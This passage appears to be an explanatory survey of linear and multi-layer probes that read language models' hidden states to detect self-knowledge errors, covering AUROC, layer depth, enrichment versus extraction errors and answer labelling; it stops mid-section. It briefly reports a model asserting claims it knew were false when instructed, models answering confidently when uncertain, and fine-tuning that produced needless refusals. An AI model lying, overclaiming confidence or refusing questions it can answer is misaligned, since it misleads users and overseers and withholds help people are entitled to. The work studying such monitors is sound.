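# Multi-layer and single-layer probes for detecting errors in what language models know about their own knowledge

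## What a self-knowledge error is and how a probe looks for one

A language model often answers in the same confident tone whether or not it can get the answer right. A self-knowledge error is a mismatch between what the model conveys about its knowledge and what it can answer correctly. Typically, the model confidently answers a question that is beyond it. One way to catch these errors is with a probe, a small classifier that takes numbers from the model's internal computation and estimates whether the model's answer is wrong, without changing the model. The model produces these numbers at many stages, so anyone who builds a probe has to decide whether to read one stage or several.

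### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a sequence of processing steps called layers. A layer's position in the sequence is its depth. At each token, a layer computes an update from that token's vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the token's vector. Because layers add to the vector rather than replace it, information from an early layer can still be present many layers later, mixed with the updates made since. The hidden state is the vector for one token after a given layer. From the last hidden state, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats the process.

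OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B, two models used in early probe research, each have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in every hidden state, so a single token produces 131,072 numbers. Most probes read the last token of the question or of the answer. A token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole text.

### The four cases

*A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines self-knowledge as a model's ability to recognise what it knows and what it does not. It distinguishes this from self-expression, the ability to put existing knowledge faithfully into words. The term "self-knowledge" can also mean knowledge of facts about oneself, such as how the model would respond to a certain prompt. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, prefers this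 second sense and classes knowing what one knows as "metaknowledge". Nearly all probe studies address the first sense.

Whether a model can answer a question and whether it tries to are separate matters, which gives four cases. The grid below follows Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*

| | The model answers confidently | The model abstains |
|---|---|---|
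| It can answer correctly | Correct answer: no error | Needless refusal: **self-knowledge error** |
| It cannot answer correctly | Wrong answer presented as fact: **self-knowledge error** | Admission of ignorance: no error |

Reducing one of these errors can increase the other. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model to refuse questions it could not answer, it also began to refuse some that it could. A fair measure therefore has to count both errors. In *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a model answers a hard question and then states, yes or no, whether it thinks it knows how to solve it. The score is the share of questions on which this statement matches whether the answer was correct, and the remaining share is the self-knowledge error rate.

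Knowing more does not by itself give a model better self-knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) reports accuracy alongside a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct. This rate roughly matches the bottom row of the grid, because it measures how often a model answered the questions it failed to get right. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that, on an earlier version of the benchmark, Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points above its predecessor, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain.

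The rows of the grid are not sharply separated, because a model may get a question right in seven attempts out of ten. *CalibraRL* (2026) points out that one incorrect response does not show that the knowledge is missing. Cheng and colleagues counted a question as known only if all ten sampled answers were correct. In *Learning to Trust Your Feelings*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2024) list a separate state for a model that has the knowledge but still answers wrongly, for instance because of the random choice among likely next tokens. Strictly, this is a failure to express knowledge. A probe trained only on answers marked right or wrong does not distinguish it from ignorance.

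Such a probe also doesn't measure how confident the answer sounds, which is part of what defines a self-knowledge error. Suppose a user asks when a small bridge opened, and the probe puts the chance of a wrong answer at 90%. If the model wrote "1912", that is probably a self-knowledge error, but "I am not sure, perhaps 1912" is not, even though the date is just as likely to be wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) makes the same criticism of hallucination research in general, arguing that checking only correctness groups confident mistakes with suitably uncertain ones. To detect self-knowledge errors, a monitor has to compare the probe's score with the confidence the answer conveyed.

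### Lies, factual errors and relational errors

A self-knowledge error differs from a lie, in which a model asserts something it has the knowledge to recognise as false. Anthropic reported both in its model Mythos 5.1. The model lied when it followed instructions to assert claims it knew to be false, which it did more often than recent Claude models when it judged the harm to be low. On factual questions that it had to answer from memory, it abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. The additional incorrect answers are self-knowledge errors, at least where the model presented them as fact.

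Wrong answers also differ in kind. A factual error is any answer that is false about the world. A relational error is a false claim that links real entities in the wrong way, such as the right person with the wrong employer. When researchers contrast the two, they use "factual error" more narrowly, for errors that involve invented or unknown entities and values. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, give an example of each using Tiztoutine, a town in Morocco. A model that has already written that the town is "located in the republic of" cannot finish with Morocco, which is a kingdom, so it writes Niger. This is a relational error because the town and the country both exist and only the link is false. A model that has written "Tiztoutine has a population of" without having the figure must make one up, which is a factual error in the narrower sense.

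Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built a large set of true and false statements. They made the false ones by replacing the correct answer with one that is true of someone else. For example, they changed "United States Army" to "United States Marine Corps" in "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army". Because all the false statements in the set are relational, a good score on it doesn't show how well a probe would detect invented entities.

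### The linear probe

Asking a model how sure it is would be simpler than using a probe, but a model's answers to questions about itself can be a poor guide to its internal state. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) asked 21 open models to judge sentences and continuations, and compared the judgments with the probabilities the models assigned to the same text. A model's judgments predicted its own probabilities no better than its similarity to other models would suggest. The experiments covered grammar and word prediction, not trivia, but they give a reason to read the hidden state directly.

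The simplest way to do so is the linear probe:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The probe computes p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where p is the estimated probability that the answer is wrong, h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. The function sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. For a toy hidden state of three numbers, h = (2, −1, 0.5), with w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −0.5, w·h + b is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6, and p is about 0.65.

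To train the probe, researchers choose w and b by ordinary logistic regression. They collect hidden states, set y = 1 where the answer is wrong and y = 0 where it is right, and look for the values of w and b that minimise the average of −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]. Each term in the average is large when the probe assigns a low probability to the true label.

The labels come from checking answers against ground truth. For paired statements, researchers write a true and a false answer in advance and show both to the model. In the other kind of item, the model generates its own answer and someone then marks it right or wrong. Only this second kind resembles the answers a monitor would check in use.

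### Computing AUROC for five answers

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct answer. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Suppose a probe scores five answers as follows.

| Answer | Marked | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | 0.9 |
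| B | right | 0.6 |
| C | wrong | 0.4 |
| D | right | 0.3 |
| E | right | 0.1 |

Two wrong answers, A and C, and three right answers, B, D and E, form six pairs. A scores above B, D and E, which makes three pairs in the correct order. C scores above D and E but below B, which adds two. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half a pair. Wu and Wei report 1 − AUROC, which they call probe error; here it would be 0.17. Some studies, such as *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), train the probe to detect correct answers instead. Reversing both the labels and the scores leaves AUROC unchanged, so the numbers remain comparable.

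AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score in the table were halved, the AUROC would still be 0.83, even though the scores would represent quite different probabilities. AUROC also doesn't determine the threshold at which the probe should flag an answer. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags A and B and classifies three of the five answers correctly, while lowering the threshold to 0.35 also flags C and raises the number correct to four.

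How well a probe detects errors also depends on whether it reads the hidden state before or after the model answers. *HARISSA* (2026) compares the two. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the AUROC was 0.63 before the answer and 0.83 after it. On BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, it was 0.81 before and 0.92 after. Before the answer, the hidden state reflects only the question. A probe for needless refusals, the top right cell of the grid, also has to work from the question, because a model that refuses leaves no answer to check. At least on the medical questions, that looks considerably harder than catching a confident wrong answer.

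### The first classifiers

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) distinguished whether a particular answer is true, which is a question about the world, from whether a model can produce the right answer, which is a question about the model. To address the question about the model, they trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were correct, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled as known and 10 labelled as unknown, so the classifier learned to predict the proportion of correct answers. The prediction came from an extra output at the question's last token.

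For the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, P(IK) separated known from unknown questions in the trivia set TriviaQA with an AUROC of 0.864. P(IK) also rose when the prompt supplied relevant information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, it went from 18% to 78% once the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer. After training on trivia alone, it did less well on other tasks, such as LAMBADA, a test of completing passages, where its AUROC was 0.606. Researchers still commonly estimate a model's knowledge from repeated samples. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) uses the same method, with 20 answers per question.

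Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model along with the new output, so their classifier was not strictly a probe. The training may have created some of the signal that the classifier used. They also noted that P(IK) might reflect how hard a question is in general rather than what this particular model knows. The same doubt applies to probes. Researchers still disagree about how much probes rely on privileged knowledge, which is information about a model's correctness that is present in its own hidden states but not in another model's. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) is one test of this.

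Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and recorded a language model's hidden states as it read each one. Without changing the language model, they trained a small neural network to classify the sentences as true or false from the hidden state of one layer. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Although the paper's title uses the word "lying", the classifier judged whether statements were true, not whether a model intended to deceive. Its accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B, compared with 50% for guessing. OPT-6.7b itself did barely better than guessing when it was given a few labelled examples and asked whether a sentence was true.

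The classifier's training sentences were all affirmative, and *Truth is Universal* (2024) recounts how Levinstein and Herrmann later showed that it failed on negated statements. Meanwhile, researchers found that a linear probe could often replace the neural network. Liang and colleagues trained one on the last token of each question to predict whether the model knew the answer, and its accuracy exceeded 85% in most set-ups. That figure somewhat overstates the probe's accuracy, because they excluded doubtful cases by labelling a question only when all five sampled answers counted as correct or all five as incorrect.

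Azaria and Mitchell also found that the best layer to probe varied. They tried five layers of each model, and the 20th of 32 worked best for OPT-6.7b and the 16th for Llama 2 7B. On 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had generated, the 28th layer worked best, and they had no good explanation for this. They suggested combining several layers in future work. Separately, they proposed using several classifiers and accepting a statement only if all or nearly all of them judged it true.

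### One layer or several

A single-layer probe applies the linear formula to the hidden state of one layer, though choosing that layer may involve training many probes. *LUMOS* (2026) trains a logistic regression on each layer and takes its final score from the layer with the highest AUROC on a development set, which is data held back for such choices. Using separate data guards against selection optimism, the overstatement that results from choosing a layer or setting on the same data used to report the score. Azaria and Mitchell's headline figures of 71% and 83% are slightly overstated in this way, since they come from whichever of five layers did best on the test topics.

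A layer ensemble keeps the separately trained probes and combines their scores. The simplest version takes the average, p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_L)/L, where L is the number of layers; others give more weight to some layers. A joint probe trains a single classifier on the hidden states of several layers at once. Its linear form is p = sigmoid(w₁·h₁ + w₂·h₂ + … + w_L·h_L + b), with all the weights fitted together. For a model with seven billion parameters, Wu and Wei count 3,584 weights in a single-layer probe and 100,352 in a probe that uses all layers, which is 3,584 for each of 28 layers. Their two probes differ in more than the number of layers, because the all-layer probe scores every token while the single-layer probe uses only the last.

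An ensemble of 28 linear probes would have as many weights as the joint probe, but it cannot always find the same patterns. Suppose there are two layers with one number each, and four answers, two wrong and two right. In the first layer, the wrong answers have the values 1 and 4, and the right ones have 0 and 3. In the second layer, the values are 0 and 3 for the wrong answers and also 0 and 3 for the right ones, in the same order. A probe on the first layer correctly orders three of the four pairs of a wrong and a right answer, for an AUROC of 0.75. A probe on the second layer can do no better than chance, so it learns to give every answer the same score, and averaging its scores with the first probe's leaves the AUROC at 0.75. A joint probe can subtract the second number from the first, which gives 1 for both wrong answers and 0 for both right ones, for an AUROC of 1. The second layer contains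 no information about errors on its own, but it contains the variation that obscures them in the first. The joint probe has to learn that subtraction from the labels, and with 28 layers of 3,584 numbers, many combinations fit a small training set by chance.

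## Where factual and relational errors arise across the layers

Extra layers help a probe only if they add information that the best single layer lacks. Studies of how models recall facts give reason to expect that they do, because layers at different depths carry out different steps of recall, and each step can fail.

### How a model recalls a fact

Each layer has two parts. The attention part uses several parallel units, called attention heads, to bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. The feed-forward part then transforms each token's vector separately. Any information that the final token's vector contains about an earlier name in the question must therefore have come through attention.

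Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how facts move through two older models, GPT-2 with 48 layers and GPT-J with 28. They used about 1,200 prompts per model. In "Beats Music is owned by", for example, the subject is Beats Music, the relation is ownership and the attribute is Apple. They stopped the final token from attending to chosen words over a few neighbouring layers and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

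Recall begins at the last token of the subject's name, where early and middle layers add related information to the hidden state. Geva and colleagues examined this with the logit lens, which passes intermediate hidden states through the model's output step to show which words each state makes most likely. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2, these included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off early feed-forward parts cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

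Meanwhile, the relation passes to the final token. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject's name lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers than the effect of blocking the subject's tokens. Attention in the middle and upper layers then extracts the attribute. Blocking attention to the subject's tokens in those layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. In 68% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention update to the final token had the eventual answer as its top word. Just before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th in the subject's hidden state, so attention selected one attribute from many.

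Geva and colleagues used only prompts that the models completed correctly, so their results don't show what happens when a model makes an error. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) partly explains why wrong answers are usually of the right type. Some attention heads respond to the relation in a prompt and very little to the subject. If the prompt asked for a country's capital, such a head would promote many capitals, whichever country was named. A model that has retrieved nothing useful about the subject can still produce a plausible answer this way.

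### Failures of enrichment and failures of extraction

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, applied the same account to false answers. They gave about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank queries to Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, and marked an answer wrong if its first token did not begin the true answer. For each wrong answer, they used the logit lens on the feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token to find the rank of the true answer.

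If the true answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one layer, they counted the knowledge as retrieved and called the error an extraction error. Otherwise, they called it an enrichment error. The cut-off was rank 320 for Llama 2 and rank 502 for the other two models.

| | Llama 2 7B | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries answered correctly | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Enrichment errors, as a share of errors | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
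| Extraction errors, as a share of errors | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

The cut-off is lenient. If ranks were random and independent across 32 layers, a token would reach the top 1% in at least one layer about 28% of the time (1 − 0.99³²). Real layers are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but in some of the extraction errors the model may never have had the answer in any useful sense.

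A causal test by Yu and colleagues supports the distinction more firmly. They added random noise to the subject's input vectors and kept the noise that made the model rank the true answer higher. They then swapped outputs between the noisy run and the original run, one component at a time. Lower-layer feed-forward components at the subject mattered most for enrichment errors, while upper-layer attention at the final token mattered most for extraction errors.

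In extraction errors, the subject was more strongly associated with the wrong answer (1.69 on a measure of similarity between input vectors) than with the true one (1.17). In enrichment errors, both associations were weaker, at 0.81 and 0.47. The wrong answer persisted in 45% of the noise samples for extraction errors, compared with 86% for enrichment errors. Yu and colleagues write that the models were less certain when making enrichment errors, but the average entropy they report, where higher means less certain, is lower for enrichment errors (4.54) than for extraction errors (4.76).

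Enrichment errors correspond only loosely to factual errors in the narrow sense, and extraction errors to relational ones, because the terms "enrichment" and "extraction" describe the cause of an error, while "factual" and "relational" describe its content. For example, a model that retrieves nothing about an obscure person may still name a real but wrong city as the birthplace, which is a relational error caused by a failure of enrichment.

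### What this implies for probes at different depths

Missing knowledge about the subject should be detectable in the lower or middle layers, before the model has settled on an answer. An error in choosing among retrieved attributes is detectable only after upper-layer attention has made the choice. A probe in the middle of the model might therefore catch some errors and a probe near the end others, so combining them could catch both.

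Yu and colleagues did not train probes, and the layer that causes an error may not be the best layer for detecting it. Signs of an early failure can persist to the last layers, where a single probe might detect both early and late failures. Their measurements partly support this, because upper-layer attention failed to favour the true answer over the subject's other attributes in both enrichment and extraction errors.

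Which token the probe reads also matters. Enrichment happens at the subject's last token, but most probes read the last token of the question or answer. Much of the information about the subject reaches that final token only in the middle and upper layers. A probe on a lower layer there might therefore miss an enrichment failure that has already happened at the subject, and moving the probe to the subject could help more than adding layers.

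Yu and colleagues could also look up the rank of the true answer because they knew what it was. A monitor doesn't have the true answer, so its probe has to rely on more general signs of error, such as a weakly encoded subject. There may be no such signs when the model chooses wrongly between two well-encoded attributes.

### Reading an attribute with a linear formula

Another approach is to read the attribute itself from the subject's hidden state and compare it with what the model wrote. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether one linear formula per relation could do the reading:

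o ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the subject's hidden state at a chosen layer, and o is the final hidden state from which the model computes the first token of the answer. W is a grid of slopes. If raising one number in s by 0.1 raises one number in o by 0.05, the matching entry in W is 0.5. The constant b is an offset, and β, a number above 1, corrects for slopes that come out too shallow. Hernandez and colleagues calculated W and b from the model's response to small changes in s, averaged over eight examples of the relation, rather than training them on labels.

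For the relation "plays the instrument", the same W and b should turn Miles Davis's hidden state into "trumpet" and Carol Jantsch's into "tuba". The researchers tried 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, using only facts that the model got right. For almost half of the relations, the formula gave the same answer as the full model for more than 60% of subjects. They also used the formula in reverse to find edits to a subject's hidden state that would change the model's answer. The edits generally succeeded on the same relations that the formula predicted well, which suggests that the model uses this information and doesn't merely contain it.

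Linear methods worked poorly for some relations. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched its answers more than 6% of the time, at any layer. The worst cases were relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these relations may have too many possible answers to encode linearly at a single layer, so the model relies on a more complicated process, possibly spread over several layers. If so, single-layer probes may have trouble with relational errors, because a typical one, giving the right person the wrong employer, has a company name as its answer. But a probe that estimates whether an answer is wrong has a simpler task than one that must name the right company, so it could still detect these errors.

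The formula's accuracy also depended on the layer. For the sport a person plays, it worked from layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J and then failed abruptly. Hernandez and colleagues hypothesize that later layers discard information about the subject in favour of information about the next word. When they removed the relation from the prompt, so that "basketball" came straight after "LeBron James", the formula kept improving in later layers. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), by contrast, linear decoders trained separately at each layer of five models improved through the middle layers and then levelled off, with the best layer in the latter half. The difference may arise because these decoders were trained on examples, while the formula was computed from the model's own slopes.

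Hernandez and colleagues used the formula to build what they call an attribute lens, which applies the formula for a chosen relation to the hidden state at each layer and converts the result into words. They tested it on 11,891 facts that GPT-J would normally complete correctly, using prompts designed to make the model give a false answer. One kind of prompt stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital of England is Oslo," and left the third statement for the model to complete. The model's top prediction was the true answer in only 2% of cases. Applied at the last mention of the subject (England in this example), the lens ranked the true answer first in 54% of cases and among the top three in 71%. A second kind of prompt stated the falsehood once and told the model to repeat it exactly. With these prompts, the model's top prediction was the true answer in 3% of cases, while the lens ranked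 the true answer first in 63% and among the top three in 78%.

So a hidden state can hold the right attribute while the model writes the wrong one. But in these tests the knowledge was present by design and the prompt supplied the falsehood, so the outputs are closer to instructed lies than to self-knowledge errors. When an error is spontaneous, the lens might not show the right attribute, because its formula approximates the model's own computation. If that computation wrongly gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, an accurate approximation should give Chicago too. A monitor would also have to identify which relation each sentence expresses and have a formula for it.

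### Why relational errors are harder

One difficulty is labelling relational errors. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to score every token of a long answer as the model writes it. To produce the labels, a language model with web search marked names, dates, citations and similar items as supported or not. They point out that many errors are relational, and that when all the entities are real, there is no invented one to detect. In such cases the labelling model sometimes marked a whole phrase, but it followed no fixed rule.

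Obeso and colleagues did not train their probe to find relational errors or score those errors separately, so their results don't show how well it detects them. The probe may have learned to detect more than the entity errors it was trained on, since the linear version for Llama 3.3 70B still had an AUROC of 0.86 on mathematics problems, which contain no entities to check. By default, the probe reads a single layer at 95% of the model's depth, so it is unclear whether other layers would help detect wrong relations.

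A deeper difficulty is that some false answers come from the same process as true ones. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model's strong association between Obama and Chicago. The association helps the model complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" correctly, but can also lead it to say he was born there.

One study collected answers from Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to 12,293 queries about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. For each false answer, the researchers blocked attention to the subject and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. If the change exceeded the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated, meaning it relied on what the model had stored about the subject. They classed the rest as unassociated. Llama 3 gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated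 errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

Cheang and colleagues then trained detectors to separate correct answers from one kind of error at a time. The AUROCs for Llama 3 were as follows.

| What the detector used | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the subject, three consecutive layers | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the final token to the subject, all layers | 0.58 | 0.92 |
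| Hidden state of the final token, last layer | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.87 |

For Mistral, the final-token probe scored 0.63 on associated errors and 0.92 on unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge rather than whether the answer is true.

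An overall AUROC can hide this weakness. For a single probe, it equals the average of the probe's AUROCs on each kind of error, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose one probe scored 0.69 on associated errors and 0.93 on unassociated ones. Associated errors made up 16% of Llama 3's errors, so the probe's overall score would be 0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93, or about 0.89. Among the most popular subjects, 14% of all answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated, so the score would fall to 0.86. Users probably ask more about well-known people than about obscure ones, so an average over a broad test set may overstate how well the probe works in practice.

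Part of the contrast in the table comes from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They defined associated errors as those that depend on the subject more than the average correct answer does, and unassociated errors as those that depend on it less, so some resemblance between associated errors and correct answers follows from the definition. They acknowledge this for attention. As independent evidence, they report that disturbing the hidden states of the subject or the final token affected correct answers and associated errors in much the same way.

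Their categories also don't match those of Yu and colleagues. Only 16% of Llama 3's errors were associated, whereas Yu and colleagues attributed 78% of Llama 2's errors to extraction. The models, questions and tests all differ. Yu and colleagues tested whether the true answer appeared anywhere in the lower part of the process, while the other test checked whether the false answer depended on the subject.

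In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) set the strength of the association themselves, which avoids the problem of sorting errors by their internal behaviour. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth city, employer and other attributes, and trained small models on descriptions of half of them. A setting between 0 and 1 controlled how often a surname determined an attribute, much as a surname ending in "-kov" might suggest a Russian birthplace. As the association grew stronger, every detector they tried got worse, including a linear probe on the layer that did best in training.

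Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in two larger models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. They asked the models factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark and grouped the answers by how often the entities in the question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. In the group with the most overlap, most detectors did barely better than chance. This is good support for Cheang and colleagues' main finding, though again the probe read only one layer at a time.

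*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) shows that when a model links a noun to the wrong action, the right one can sometimes still be read from its activations. In each trial, the prompt randomly paired eight nouns with eight action words, added a block of meaningless tokens and asked which action went with one of the nouns. Since the pairs changed every time, the model could not rely on stored knowledge. On average across 14 models, a linear probe picked the right action in about 32% of the trials the model got wrong, compared with 12.5% for random guessing among the eight. When the researchers kept the pairs the same and asked about a different noun, the probe's answer generally changed to match, so the probe was not just detecting which words were present.

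Disagreement between the probe's answer and the model's was a useful warning sign. A score based on it detected errors with an AUROC 0.079 higher than the model's own confidence did, whereas the probe's confidence alone added almost nothing. The score's AUROC was only 0.025 higher than that of the model's output entropy, which needs no probe, and this difference could have been due to chance. When the two answers disagreed, the researchers also pushed the hidden state towards the probe's answer, and accuracy rose by an average of 17 percentage points across eight models.

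Ravulapalli and colleagues argue that Cheang and colleagues' explanation cannot account for this case. But the case doesn't contradict the finding about stored facts, because the random pairs involve no misleading association like the one between Obama and Chicago, and for stored facts the right attribute may be absent or much weaker than the wrong one.

Checking outside the model runs into a similar problem. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searches a training corpus of about four trillion tokens to decide when a model should look something up. One check looks for rare entities in the question. Another flags a generated claim if the two entities it connects never occur near each other in the corpus. Min and colleagues note that a claim is suspect if its entities never occur together, but that occurring together doesn't confirm it, because the entities may be related in some other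 way. Obama and Chicago often occur together, so the false claim that Obama was born in Chicago would pass unless a checker verified the relation itself.

### Layer-by-layer results for each type of error

The most direct test would sort a set of errors by type, train a probe at every layer, and report each layer's AUROC for each type. If errors from unknown entities and wrong relations were best detected at different layers, and a combined probe beat the best single layer on both, there would be direct evidence for probing several layers, rather than only inference from mechanisms. No such study appears to have been published.

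Existing work only partly addresses where factual and relational errors arise across the layers. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, measured linear probes across the layers of three models, but reported results by benchmark, not by type of error. *H-Neurons* (2025) tested familiar facts separately from invented entities, using questions such as who makes a medicine that does not exist. Its detector performed consistently on both, but it read selected neurons and was not compared layer by layer. In early experiments for *Inside-Out* (2025), separate probes for each of four relations led to much the same conclusions as one shared probe. This suggests that a probe need not specialise by relation, but not that it can detect every kind of relational error.

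Cheang and colleagues measured hidden states at every layer for each type of error, but did not train probes at those layers. In layers 10 to 15 of Llama 3, the subject's vectors were about 5% shorter for unassociated errors than for correct answers, while those for associated errors were about the same length. At the final token, hidden states within each group had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 in early layers (1 means the same direction). By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, but only to 0.5 for unassociated errors. These measurements suggest that a probe for missing knowledge would work at the subject from the middle layers and at the final token somewhat later. They don't suggest a layer where a probe would detect associated errors, because the measurements for those errors stayed close to those for correct answers throughout.

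Multi-step questions can fail at more than one point. A model asked where a company's founder was born must recall the founder before it can recall the birthplace. *Masked by Consensus* tested HotpotQA, a set of such questions, and found that a model's own hidden states began to give an advantage over another model's about 25% to 40% of the way through the layers, as on its other factual sets. The comparison did not separate errors in recalling the first fact from errors in recalling the second, so it does not test the different-depths idea.

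## Marking answers against ground truth

Researchers use labels both to train a probe and to score it, so its AUROC is only as meaningful as the marking that produced those labels. Studies differ in what their labels record and how often those labels are wrong.

### Three labels for one question

A label can record whether an answer is true, whether the model can reliably produce the true answer, or whether the confidence the model conveys matches that reliability. For example, a model that chooses tokens with some randomness might answer "What is the capital of Australia?" with Canberra six times out of ten and Sydney the other four.

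| Answer | Times given | Is it true? | Can the model reliably answer? | Does the confidence fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra." | 4 | Yes | No | No |
| "I think Canberra, but I'm not sure." | 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Sydney." | 3 | No | No | No |
| "Possibly Sydney, I'm not sure." | 1 | No | No | Yes |

The truth label varies from answer to answer, while the ability label applies to the question and is the same in every row. Here the ability label follows Cheng and colleagues' strict rule, which requires ten correct answers out of ten. The confidence label depends on how the answer's wording compares with that ability. An unhedged "Canberra" is true but overconfident, because the model gets the question wrong four times in ten.

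If six correct answers out of ten counted as knowing, the ability label would change to "yes" and every confidence label would reverse. Even the confidence of an unhedged "Sydney" would then match the model's ability, because the model would know the correct answer and would only have failed to give it. One way to avoid the cut-off is to convert the confidence expressed in the wording into a percentage and compare it with the model's 60% accuracy.

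Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and answers Canberra six times and Sydney four times. A probe that reads only the question cannot distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones, because the hidden state is the same before all ten. At best it can predict that 60% will be right. In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained such a probe but generated only one answer per question, because sampling several took too much time and money. With one randomly sampled answer, the Australia question would have a 60% chance of being marked as known.

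Whether a model answers correctly also depends on how it picks its tokens. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) separately labelled ten extra answers to each trivia question. Llama 7B got 43% of the TriviaQA test questions wrong when it always took the most likely token, and 77% of its answers were wrong when it sampled at random.

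A model can answer consistently and still be wrong, so its samples still need to be marked. In *LUMOS*, the 7-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo 2 answered multiple-choice questions about events after its training. On one set, its most common choice made up 74% of its answers on average, but only 34% of its answers were right.

### Paired statements and the model's own answers

Researchers know the labels of paired statements in advance. Each false statement is matched with a true one that shares most of its words, so the difficulty of the topic cannot explain a probe's success. Half the items are errors, regardless of which model is tested.

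A model's own answers can be split unevenly between right and wrong. In Suresh and colleagues' data, Vicuna 7B got 85% of the TriviaQA test questions wrong, and Llama 3.1 8B got 26% wrong. The researchers left Llama 3.1 out of a second trivia set because more than 95% of its answers were wrong. Right and wrong answers can also differ in ways that have little to do with knowledge. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that simple measures of answer length often detected errors as well as elaborate methods did.

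But testing a probe on paired statements doesn't measure how well it detects the model's own errors. If a model that would have said "Canberra" is given "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the statement conflicts with its prediction, and a probe could score well by detecting the conflict. If the model wrote "Sydney" itself, there may be no conflict to detect. This might be why the best layer changed when Azaria and Mitchell switched to sentences the model had generated.

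### How Wu and Wei built the Truth set

Wu and Wei made more than a million paired statements without anyone marking them. They started from Wikidata5M, a collection of facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Bruce Darnell, military branch, United States Army". They chose 38 relations in which a subject usually has only one object, because a swapped object could also be true if the subject had more than one. They then dropped one relation, for which they could supply false objects for only 758 of 1,657 subjects.

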